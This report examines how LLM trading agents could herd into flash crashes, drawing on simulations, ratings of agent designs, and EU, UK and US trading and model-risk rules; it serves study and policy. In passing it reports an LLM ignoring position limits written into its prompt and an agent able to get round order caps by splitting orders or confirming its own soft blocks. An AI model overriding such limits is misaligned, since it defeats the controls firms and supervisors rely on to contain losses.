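US share prices fell by about 9% on 6 May 2010 and recovered within the hour. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September. According to WatersTechnology's summary of the report, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, to hedge a holding of shares. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The trader's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

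Under this rule, the algorithm's own selling can make it sell faster. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If other traders react by passing contracts quickly among themselves and volume rises to 40,000, the algorithm sells 3,600, even though nobody has become more willing to hold them. A backtest on recorded volume would not show this, because the recording does not include other traders' reactions to the algorithm.

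Many buyers also left the market. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* outlines the official report, which examines how participants withdrew and liquidity disappeared until some securities traded at absurd prices. The crash is therefore a good precedent for feedback between trading programs, but a weaker one for herding by copies of one agent, because a single large seller set it off and the other programs followed different rules.

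### How three LLMs respond to bad news

Wang and Saxena first measured the trading decisions of three LLMs: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then simulated a market of agents that decide the same way. Each model received 108 market snapshots, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots combined nine recent price changes (from −6% to +6%), three stocks, and a 300-share position that was either new or 3% below its purchase price. Half included an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

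| Situation | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline: share of answers that sell | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| No headline, falling price, position losing money: highest share that sell | 0% | 89% | 33% |

When the models sold in response to the headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without a headline, they behaved quite differently from one another, and Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new. Each percentage in the second row is based on only nine answers.

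A more elaborate prompt, in which analysts summarised the news and a risk manager urged caution, did not stop the selling. Luna sold in at least 20 of 27 cases and DeepSeek in at least 25, whether the news was the investigation, a profit warning or the chief executive's resignation.

Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes. All three models sold everything in response to the fake Emulex press release. When shown a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna nearly always held and usually answered that the report needed confirmation. The replayed tweet referred to "the President", whereas the original named Barack Obama. When the name was restored, Gemini sold 28% of the time instead of 96%, and most of the answers in which it didn't sell mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Gemini had apparently recognised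 the episode, so a test with the original wording would have made it look far more sceptical of new hoaxes than it is.

### Hundreds of agents in one market

The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100, for an hour. Selling pushes the price down. Programmed value traders push it back up by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, the decision time Wang and Saxena measured for TradingAgents. The agents decide at staggered times, and each buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

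In this market, the speed of selling matters more than the amount. If someone sells s shares a second, the price settles where value traders buy shares at the same rate, which is s/80 dollars below $100. One simulated shock is a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of 2.5%, and the simulated fall was 2.6%. Four hundred agents together hold the same number of shares, but if they all sell within one four-minute cycle, they sell 500 a second, and the formula gives a fall of 6.25%. The average simulated fall was deeper, about 9.6%, probably because orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares and each one moves the price further as volatility rises.

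The fake headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. When 100 DeepSeek agents were also trading, it led to a flash crash in only 2% of runs, but that share rose to 30% for 150 agents and 92% for 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model made the decisions.

Agents can also worsen a crash that they did not start. A larger program, selling 220,000 shares in five minutes, lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 17.3% because the agents sold as their losses grew. With 400 Gemini agents, it fell only 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect. The amplification therefore depends on the model, unlike the crash after the headline.

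### Halts and limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena then added three controls. The fast halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, without waiting for the LLM. The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. They also simulated Limit Up-Limit Down, the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

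| Controls | Fake headline | Smaller sell program | Larger sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The fast halt and hard limits together prevented the crash after the headline and removed the extra fall in the other two cases. The exchange pause did not begin in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. It begins only after the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes, and that average falls along with the price. If a price dropped evenly from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average would be $96.80 and the lower limit $91.96,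 so trading would continue.

Even without a shock, the fast halt at its standard setting stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times an hour, because their own trades moved the price. At ten minutes each, those halts would take up as much as 24 minutes of every hour. DeepSeek agents triggered it 0.6 times an hour. A less sensitive setting reduced these rates to 1.5 for Gemini and 0.2 for DeepSeek, and still kept the price fall in each shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

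An agent's response to reaching its loss limit also matters. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss order, which sells the position at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each wave of selling pushed more agents past their limits. A stop-loss that protects a single agent in a backtest can therefore be dangerous when hundreds of agents use it.

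But halting is safe here partly because the stock is still worth $100 and the value traders always come back. The holder of an expiring oil contract in April 2020 had no assurance of either. Wang and Saxena also tested true news that lowered the stock's value by 8%. Agents without controls overshot the new value by about 10%, leaving their investors 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held. This supports halting after true news too, but the value traders in this test still knew exactly what the stock was worth.

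### How much depends on the assumptions?

The crash requires many agents to sell quickly. Two assumptions make this more likely: each agent sells its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrive within one decision cycle. Wang and Saxena varied these and other settings, and measured how often the headline caused a crash with the DeepSeek agents' decisions:

| Setting | 200 agents | 400 agents |
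|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93% | 100% |
| Each sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Price impact does not grow with volatility | 0% | 100% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |

The result for 200 agents is fragile, because most of these changes prevent nearly all the crashes. The result for 400 agents holds under every change except varied decision cycles, where it takes 600 agents to crash the market in 97% of runs. So the mechanism is convincing, but the number of agents needed depends heavily on timing. Faster agents are no safer, since the larger sell program caused a fall of 35.9% instead of 17.3% when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds.

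Real agents may bunch together in other ways. A Robinhood customer can have an agent check the market every morning. If thousands did so, their agents wouldn't see a false headline published at noon until the next morning. The company might have denied it by then, but if no one had, the agents' orders could all arrive at about the same time.

The number of agents needed to cause a crash also depends on the size of their positions. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, a lot for a retail account. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash. Wang and Saxena compare that number to about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. With an average position of $3,000, a crash would take roughly 15,000 agents, or 10% of those accounts, all holding the same stock and following the same model's decisions.

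Most runs drew the agents' decisions from the table of measured probabilities. As a check, Wang and Saxena had Luna make a new decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' own sales had already moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five with 400, the same as with the table. Unlike many deployed agents, Luna could not search for a second source in this test, so the simulation probably overstates how readily those agents would act on an unconfirmed report.

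### Fund investors that learn by trial and error

Agents can harm each other by selling into a falling market or by joining a run on a fund. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared LLMs with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in a game where 30 of a fund's 50 investors choose whether to redeem their shares or stay.

An investor who redeems gets 1. One who stays gets

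2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0.4 to 1 in the experiments, and W is the number of others who redeem. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else redeems but only 0.79 when all 29 others do. Staying is the better choice only if fewer than 20 others redeem. Below a θ of 0.5 it is always best to redeem, and above about 0.77 it is always best to stay.

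When only one investor could redeem, both kinds of agent switched from redeeming to staying at about the right point, 0.5. A test of a single agent would have shown little difference between them.

With 30 investors, the Q-learning agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The LLM agents, 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1 with identical instructions, agreed at extreme values of θ but split at intermediate ones. In their reasoning texts, some agents expected everyone to stay, while others expected a run or planned for the worst case.

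Anand and colleagues then added default risk. With probability θ the fund's investments paid 2, and otherwise they paid nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should not have changed their behaviour. The LLM agents hardly changed theirs, but the Q-learning agents redeemed together at almost every level of θ, including levels at which staying was clearly better. This pattern, which did not occur without default risk, is the main result in the researchers' summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

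The cause is a learning pattern called the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never sat on a stove again, even a cold one. A Q-learning agent estimates the payoff of each action, and after trying one, it updates that estimate to 90% of the old value plus 10% of the latest payoff. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so the estimate for staying is near its true average of 1.6. Five defaults in a row lower it to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. Five given rounds have only a 0.03% chance of all ending in default, but each agent meets this level of θ about 20,000 times, since training spreads 500,000 rounds across 25 levels.

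After that, the agent chooses to stay only when it occasionally experiments at random, and it does this less often as training continues, so it seldom finds out that its estimate is too low. Its redemptions also reduce what the others earn by staying. If all 29 others redeem, the true average payoff from staying falls to 1.05, and a single default then pushes the estimate down to 0.94.

This is good evidence that trial-and-error learning can produce a run without an economic reason for one. It is weaker evidence about real trading policies, which are usually neural networks trained differently. The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate. If each payoff had a weight of 1% instead of 10%, the fall from 1.6 to below 1 would take 47 defaults in a row.

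The LLM agents' instructions stated the payoff formula, which is an unusual advantage because real investors have to guess how much a fund would lose in a run. The agents' calm in this game therefore doesn't contradict the selling in Wang and Saxena's test, where the models received an alarming headline and no estimate of the stock's value.

### A market made up of LLM traders

In Wang and Saxena's market, programmed traders who know the stock's value bring the price back. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, relied on LLMs to do this instead. Eight GPT-4o agents traded a share with an expected dividend of $1.40 a round. Cash earned 5%, so the share was worth $1.40/0.05, or $28. The agents were two ordinary investors, two optimists, two speculators and two market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell.

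When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28 within 15 rounds. When it started at $56, it remained far above $28. Lopez-Lira concludes that LLM agents corrected undervaluation better than overvaluation under these conditions. The design may explain part of the difference, since there were optimists but no pessimists and nobody could sell short. The rise from $14 is mildly reassuring about recovery after a crash, but the test started at the low price and did not include the selling that would have driven the price down.

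The agents also followed their assigned strategies even when doing so lost money. A developer who gives thousands of customers the same momentum strategy should therefore not expect the model to abandon it in a crash. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found more accurate pricing, with LLM agents mostly trading near the asset's true value in experiments that usually produce bubbles among people. Their final portfolios were more alike than those of human traders, which suggests less variety in their strategies.

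### Do shared models cause correlated trading?

Several measurements suggest that LLMs make similar decisions. Wang and Saxena cite studies in which errors were correlated across models and eight LLMs made related predictions of stock prices. In another study they cite, ten LLM forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. This implies an average correlation of about 0.68 under the usual formula, in which n forecasters with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

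However, sharing a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting alike. In the simulated market, mixing three models hardly reduced the crashes after the headline, because all three treated the headline as a reason to sell. Mixing did help when prices fell without news. In that case, the larger sell program caused a 12.8% fall with mixed models, compared with 17.3% with DeepSeek agents alone. In the fund game, copies of the same model disagreed when the situation had no clear answer.

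Different instructions can make agents with the same model behave differently, as Lopez-Lira's traders did, but this variety helps only if some of the agents will hold or buy. In Wang and Saxena's test with five types of investor, those told to buy and hold or to look for value mostly ignored the headline. But the types told to follow momentum sold when prices fell, so Luna agents, which had been harmless in the larger sell program, deepened the price fall in that program from 9.2% to 12.7%.

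Private information can also make agents' rules alike while making their actions differ. When Anand and colleagues gave each LLM investor a slightly different estimate of the fund's strength, the agents all adopted the same kind of rule, redeeming if their estimate fell below a threshold. In the paper's example, with θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates fell on different sides of the threshold. This differs from the paper's summary, where Anand and colleagues claim that private information leads LLMs to take the same action.

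On balance, correlated trading is most likely when clear bad news reaches many agents that hold the same asset, whichever models they use. These findings all come from experiments, and correlated orders from real accounts would be much stronger evidence. A fair comparison would also include human investors, who may sell on the same headline but probably take longer and spread their orders out more.

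### The Bank of England on herding and market-wide halts

The Bank of England has begun to test for this risk. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs in stressed markets, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Her letter, which lawmakers published on 16 April 2026, also rejected the committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

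Breeden went further in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech published on 30 June. She warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She also asked, as a research question rather than a proposed rule, whether markets need an emergency mechanism that could restrict or halt all trading at once if AI models malfunctioned and prices collapsed. She noted that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly.

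Wang and Saxena's results give reason to ask, as she does, whether existing safeguards are enough, since the simulated exchange pause missed every headline crash. They also suggest that a market-wide halt would be a poor substitute for controls on each agent. A false report about one company might crash its shares without moving the whole market enough to justify a halt.

The Bank is studying such questions with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which was still under way in June, puts LLM portfolio managers into a simulated market. The partners plan to compare the LLMs with rule-based agents, which should help separate the effect of LLMs from the older problem of many programs selling at once. They also plan to look for the causes of correlated behaviour and test ways to change it.

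## What makes an agent robust in the eyes of researchers and supervisors?

Researchers who rate the robustness of trading agents look for safety mechanisms in the design, such as a halt that doesn't wait for the LLM. Supervisors require trading firms to test their systems and to keep controls that can block or cancel orders. Both favour hard limits, which are caps on losses, positions or orders enforced by software outside the model. But neither the ratings nor the rules set a maximum loss for conditions the agent has never encountered. US model-risk guidance for banks also excludes AI agents.

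### Four criteria for surviving a crash

Wang and Saxena rated their 15 academic designs with a framework they call FARSIGHT. Of its nine criteria, five concern security and four concern robustness. The robustness criteria follow the course of a crisis. The raters looked for specific evidence in each design's published paper, and fixed rules turned that evidence into full, partial or no credit.

| Criterion | Full credit | Partial credit |
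|---|---|---|
| Early awareness of a crash | Statistical detection of anomalies, such as a VIX threshold, together with an automatic trigger | Only one of these, or a judgement of the market's state from news and sentiment |
| Fast reaction | A halt or safe mode that starts without waiting for the LLM | An automatic freeze or cancellation of orders that may pass through the LLM, or a risk agent that can overrule the others without a long debate |
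| Containment of losses | Numerical limits, together with software that enforces them without approval from the LLM or a person | Only one of these, a tendency to cut risk after losses, or limits that work at several levels or adjust to volatility |
| Recovery | A procedure that starts after a crash, together with a post-mortem, new risk settings or learning from past outcomes | Some of these, but not the full combination |

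TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 designs, earned partial credit on all four criteria. For early awareness, it has "bull" and "bear" researcher agents that debate market conditions, but it has no statistical signal. For fast reaction, its risk-management team can overrule a trade, but only by exchanging messages with the other agents. The same team tries to contain losses, and the developers reported small drawdowns, but no rule forces a sale or a halt at a given loss. For recovery, the design learns continuously from past results but has no special procedure after a crash.

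An agent could earn full credit for fast reaction with little code. The fast halt in Wang and Saxena's simulation would qualify, and it needs only a rule that freezes new orders when the price falls by more than three standard deviations within a minute.

### Ratings of 15 designs

Wang and Saxena started with 127 candidate papers and kept the 15 that described a distinct agent making its own decisions in enough detail to rate. None received full credit on any robustness criterion:

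| Criterion | No credit | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early awareness | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fast reaction | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Containment of losses | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Recovery | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Twelve of the 15 papers received no credit on at least one of the four criteria, and eight of those received none on any. TradingAgents, QuantAgent and TradingGroup received at least some credit on all four. No paper described a halt that works without waiting for the LLM.

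Some of the partial ratings for fast reaction look generous. Under the rules, a risk agent earns credit if it can overrule other agents without several rounds of debate, but Wang and Saxena write that the risk team in TradingAgents acts through "message-passing and debate". QuantAgent earned its credit for automatic alerts, although the rules specify freezing or cancelling orders. If the rules were applied strictly, only TradingGroup would keep its credit, because its stop-loss thresholds cancel orders automatically. That would leave 14 of the 15 designs without credit on at least one criterion.

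Other ratings look too low. Wang and Saxena describe FinCon, in which a manager agent directs several analysts, as having "feedback-driven risk control". That seems to qualify for partial credit on containment or recovery, but FinCon received none on any criterion. Raising its rating would not change the main finding, because FinCon would still lack a fast halt.

### How reliable are the ratings?

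Two people rated every design separately and agreed on 126 of 135 ratings. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. So people who know the field can apply the rules consistently. This doesn't show that the ratings are correct, since both raters used the same rules and could misread a paper in the same way.

An LLM agreed with them much less. Wang and Saxena gave ChatGPT Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, the definitions of the criteria and compared its ratings of five designs with the human ones. It disagreed on 24 of 45 judgements, or 53%. Three-quarters of the disagreements were about robustness:

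| Type of criterion | Judgements | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 20 | 18 |
| Security | 25 | 6 |

Wang and Saxena suggest that security criteria are easier for an LLM to rate because many papers discuss attacks such as prompt injection, while papers on trading agents seldom use terms like "fast-path interrupt". They also found that the LLM missed details in long papers. Both explanations are plausible, but the LLM may have been right in some cases. For example, it gave FinCon some credit on all four robustness criteria, which fits the paper's description of FinCon's design better than the human ratings do.

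The ratings of the papers also differ from ratings of the code. For the seven designs with released code, Wang and Saxena had another LLM, Claude Sonnet 5.5, search the program files for the same evidence three separate times. Fixed rules again turned the evidence into ratings. The code ratings matched the paper ratings in 39 of 63 cases, were higher in 21, and were lower in three.

Ten of the 21 improvements are not reassuring. They came from two security criteria, and all ten occurred because the released code cannot send orders, which gives an attacker less to exploit. That protection disappears once a developer connects the agent to a broker.

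All three of the worse ratings were for QuantAgent. According to Wang and Saxena, it had the strongest robustness profile of all 15 designs on paper, but its code contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that the paper describes. Similarly, FinMem's developers disabled the risk-averse part of its prompt in the released version. It kept its partial credit for containment only because the audit counted inactive code as partial evidence. When Wang and Saxena ignored partial evidence, the number of matching ratings fell from 39 to 31.

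The true match may be even lower, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 could see the paper ratings and they may have influenced its answers. The figure of 39 out of 63 compares what researchers designed with what they released. Both ratings can be correct even when they differ, so the figure is not an error rate for the paper ratings.

### A control in the design and a result in a test

A FARSIGHT rating records whether a safety mechanism exists, not how an agent behaves. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, DeepSeek agents deepened a crash that Luna agents left unchanged. Both groups had the same design and no controls, so FARSIGHT would rate them equally.

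A mechanism can also earn full credit even if it works badly. An alarm based on a VIX threshold satisfies the rule for early awareness no matter how often it is wrong. The crisis indicator described earlier, which was on for 61% of the test period, would qualify if a developer attached it to an automatic trigger.

The containment rule has a more serious weakness. A stop-loss that sells at a 3% loss meets both conditions for full credit, because it has a numerical limit and software enforces it. Yet when hundreds of agents used such a stop-loss in the simulation, most shocks turned into a collapse. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that an agent halt at its loss limit instead of selling, but their scoring rules don't distinguish between the two.

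A tester could measure each criterion. For early awareness, the tester can count the crises the agent flagged in time and its false alarms per year. For reaction, the tester can simulate a shock and record how many seconds pass before orders stop. The measure of containment is the largest loss across a set of scenarios. The measure of recovery could be the time until the agent resumes trading and how much of the rebound it missed.

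Unlike these measurements, a design rating doesn't depend on the chosen scenarios. It is also much cheaper, because it requires only reading. The rating is a reasonable first filter. If a paper describes no way to stop the agent quickly, a buyer should ask whether one exists before paying for months of tests. But a good rating is much weaker grounds for trusting the agent with money.

### What hard limits can and cannot do

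Hard limits are especially useful in unfamiliar conditions because they work even when the agent doesn't recognise the condition. If an agent may hold at most 5% of its portfolio in any one share, it loses at most 5% of the portfolio when that share falls to zero, whether the cause is fraud, a cyberattack or something nobody foresaw. The cap has the same effect when the LLM misunderstands the news or an attacker has changed its instructions.

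A limit is hard only if it is enforced outside the model. Developers often write limits into the prompt, but an LLM may ignore them, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did in the LiveMACE test. Software that checks each order before it is sent can reject every violation it is programmed to detect.

Wang and Saxena suggest several limits for this software:

- No new position larger than 2% of the portfolio.
- No trading in restricted securities.
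- No market orders, which accept any available price, after hours.
- Loss limits for each security, each sector and each day.
- Approval from two independent signals before a large or urgent order.

They also recommend calculating losses from the broker's data instead of text that the LLM has processed, because otherwise the limit could fail along with the model. The agent in TradeTrap whose records wrongly showed that it still held shares would have passed any position limit based on those records.

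A loss limit acts only after a loss, so it cannot stop one that happens in a single jump, like the 12% gap in the earlier scenario. A position limit applies beforehand, and a smaller position would have reduced that loss.

Even a position limit rests on assumptions about the market. Letting an agent put at most 25% of its portfolio into any one asset caps the loss on that asset at 25% of the portfolio only if the price can't fall below zero. An agent that put 25% into the May oil contract at the opening price on the day it went negative would have lost 78% of its whole portfolio. For assets whose price can go negative, the developer should base the limit on the loss in an extreme scenario rather than on the purchase price.

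Limits can also be too tight. A cap that prevents an agent from building up a dangerous position may also prevent it from buying a hedge, and a halt can leave it holding an asset whose price is still falling. So the developer has to test the limits as well as the agent.

### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

Supervisors wrote rules of this kind for conventional algorithms long before LLM agents began to trade. The main EU text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms, and it supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets.

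The regulation neither mentions nor excludes AI. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that the EU's markets regulator has interpreted "algorithmic trading" broadly. An LLM agent that decides a firm's orders would therefore very probably count.

Articles 5 to 8 cover testing and deployment. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must have clear methods for developing and testing it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment. The methods must ensure, among other things, that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also check that its system works correctly with the exchange's, test in an environment separate from live trading, and, before the algorithm goes live, set limits on its orders and positions.

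It is unclear what counts as a substantial update to an LLM agent. Replacing the model presumably does, since the earlier tests found large differences between models in the same framework. But a provider may also change a model without changing its name, which could alter the agent's decisions even though the firm's own code stays the same. A firm could detect this by giving the model the same test cases every day and treating a clear change in its answers as an update.

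Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", the means to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. Article 15 also requires controls on each order before it reaches the market, including limits on price, value and volume. Wang and Saxena argue that the 15 designs fall below the standard for ordinary algorithms, because none describes hard limits or interrupts outside the LLM. They are right about the designs, but the legal duty falls on the trading firm, so a firm that used one of these designs would have to add the missing controls itself.

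The kill functionality cancels orders that are still waiting but does not close positions, so it would not have helped a firm that already held May oil contracts in April 2020. It also may not meet FARSIGHT's criterion for fast reaction, because if a person has to notice the problem and press a button, the agent may send many more orders first.

### Stress tests at twice the recent peak

Under Article 10, a firm must test once a year whether its systems and controls can withstand "increased order flows or market stresses". The firm designs the tests to suit its business, but the European Commission prescribes two of them. One uses twice the highest number of messages that the firm sent and received in the previous six months. The other uses twice its highest trading volume over the same period.

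Suppose that over six months a firm's systems handled at most 30,000 messages in any one minute, and the firm traded at most 2 million shares on any one day. The firm must then test its systems at 60,000 messages a minute and 4 million shares a day. The article doesn't specify a unit of time, so the minute and the day are assumptions here. The unit matters because a system that can handle twice the traffic of its busiest day may still fail in a minute with ten times the usual traffic.

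The required level depends heavily on recent peak traffic. If a shock raised traffic to 150,000 messages a minute, five times the previous peak, the test at 60,000 would have covered less than half of it. The new peak would then raise the required level to 300,000 messages a minute, but only for six months.

A crisis can also fall between two tests, because the tests are annual but each one uses only six months of data. A firm that tests every January uses its peaks from July to December, so the extreme trading of March and April 2020 would not have affected its January 2021 test. Using the highest peak ever recorded would close this gap with little extra work, though it would still tie the test to past conditions.

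The prescribed tests suit a fast algorithm better than an LLM agent. An agent that places 20 orders a day would have to handle 40, which almost any system can do. The LLM is more likely to be the bottleneck. If a firm runs 500 agents and they all request a decision at once, the LLM provider may delay or refuse some requests. A firm that counts only its messages to and from exchanges would not test for this.

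Nor do the volume tests cover most of the novel conditions in the earlier sections:

| Condition | Why twice the peak volume doesn't test it |
|---|---|
| A negative price | One message is enough to break a formula that assumes positive prices |
| A 12% gap at the opening | The loss occurs before any trading |
| Vanished liquidity | Trading volume may fall instead of rising |
| A reversed correlation | The number of orders can stay the same |
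| A false headline | The agent may place only one order, for its whole position |
| Wrong records of holdings | The errors build up at ordinary volumes |

The general requirement to withstand market stresses could cover all six, and firms are free to test them. But a firm that runs the two prescribed tests and interprets "market stresses" narrowly can complete the exercise without presenting its agent with any unfamiliar decisions.

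### The European authority's 2026 briefing

On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published guidance on how national supervisors should apply these rules. The guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), draws on a 2024 joint review of firms' order controls. That review followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

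According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, the briefing says firms must be able to show that their controls are well calibrated and effective, not just that they exist. Firms should apply these controls to all orders and instruments, and use cumulative checks so that an algorithm cannot avoid a limit by splitting an order.

Suppose a firm blocks any single order above $50,000 but has no cumulative limit. An agent that wants to buy $400,000 of a share can send ten orders of $40,000, and all of them will pass. With a cumulative limit of $100,000 an hour, the third order would fail, because it would bring the total to $120,000. An LLM agent may respond to a rejected order by trying smaller ones, without intending to evade the limit.

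The briefing also distinguishes between hard blocks, which reject an order outright, and soft blocks, which a person can override after a warning. Developers of LLM agents have to be careful about who receives the warning, because a soft block offers little protection if the agent can override it by confirming the order itself.

Macfarlanes reports that ESMA expects firms to consider how AI influences their trading algorithms in their annual self-assessment. This could bring distribution shift into the assessment, since a firm that takes the question seriously would have to examine how its agent behaves outside its training data. But the briefing creates no separate test for AI, and ESMA (2026) describes it as a non-binding tool that complements existing requirements. Supervisors can use it to ask firms better questions, but a firm breaks the law only if it violates the underlying rules.

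### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the EU regulation after leaving the EU. This version, which appears in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, places the same duty on firms to establish testing methods before deployment or a substantial update. Its Article 10 also requires tests at twice the six-month peaks. ESMA's briefing does not apply in the UK.

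Since 2025, the FCA has also offered AI Live Testing, a voluntary scheme to support firms that want to try out AI systems in live use. Live testing can reveal faults that a test environment hides, such as those triggered by the way customers phrase their instructions. But like any short forward test, it may not coincide with rare market conditions.

### US guidance that leaves out agents

US regulators provide more guidance on trading controls than on testing AI agents. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, as Wang and Saxena note. Because the rule applies to the broker, it can also stop an oversized order from a retail customer's agent, but it doesn't require anyone to test how that agent makes decisions.

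On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced new guidance issued with the other two federal banking agencies in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance replaced banks' main text on testing models, a 2011 document that bankers knew by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The new number is SR 26-2, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

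The guidance sets out principles for developing, testing, validating and monitoring models. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for not following it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance covers a simple statistical model that forecasts share returns but excludes an LLM agent that trades on the forecast, even though the agent is harder to predict. Its definition of a model also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. That would usually include a fixed position limit, so the guidance covers neither the agent nor the simplest hard limits on it. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a reinforcement learning policy, which fits the definition of a model but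 which a supervisor might also call agentic, a word the OCC's bulletin doesn't define.

Banks still have a general duty to manage their risks. *SR 26-2 lands*, by the software vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote that leaves the controls for tools outside the guidance to a bank's own risk management and governance. This may not be enough. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. However, the survey covers AI models in general, many of which can't place orders.

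The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about trading agents on registered brokerages and asked for answers by the end of July. Both suggest that US policy on agents may change, but a request for comments is usually an early step towards a rule.

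### The EU AI Act and credit scoring

The EU AI Act requires robustness, but for different financial uses. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but not trading, so an agent that only trades shares would not have to meet Article 15. The Act may still matter to trading firms in other ways. *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, by Manta and Marinai, lists the Act among the subjects that ESMA's briefing addresses.

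The requirement does not yet apply to credit scoring. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how robust a system must be. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 3% of the applicants it approves will default, which is accurate in normal years. Then a recession brings a kind of unemployment absent from the training data, and 8% default. It is unclear from the article whether that error is acceptable or whether the provider should have tested the model on such a recession. Supervisors and the bodies that write technical standards will have to decide. They could start by requiring results from at least one period of stress that the provider left out of the training data.

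### What each regime asks a firm to show

The regimes differ most in whom they bind and whether they cover an LLM trading agent at all:

| Regime | Who must act | What they must show or do | Does it cover an LLM trading agent? |
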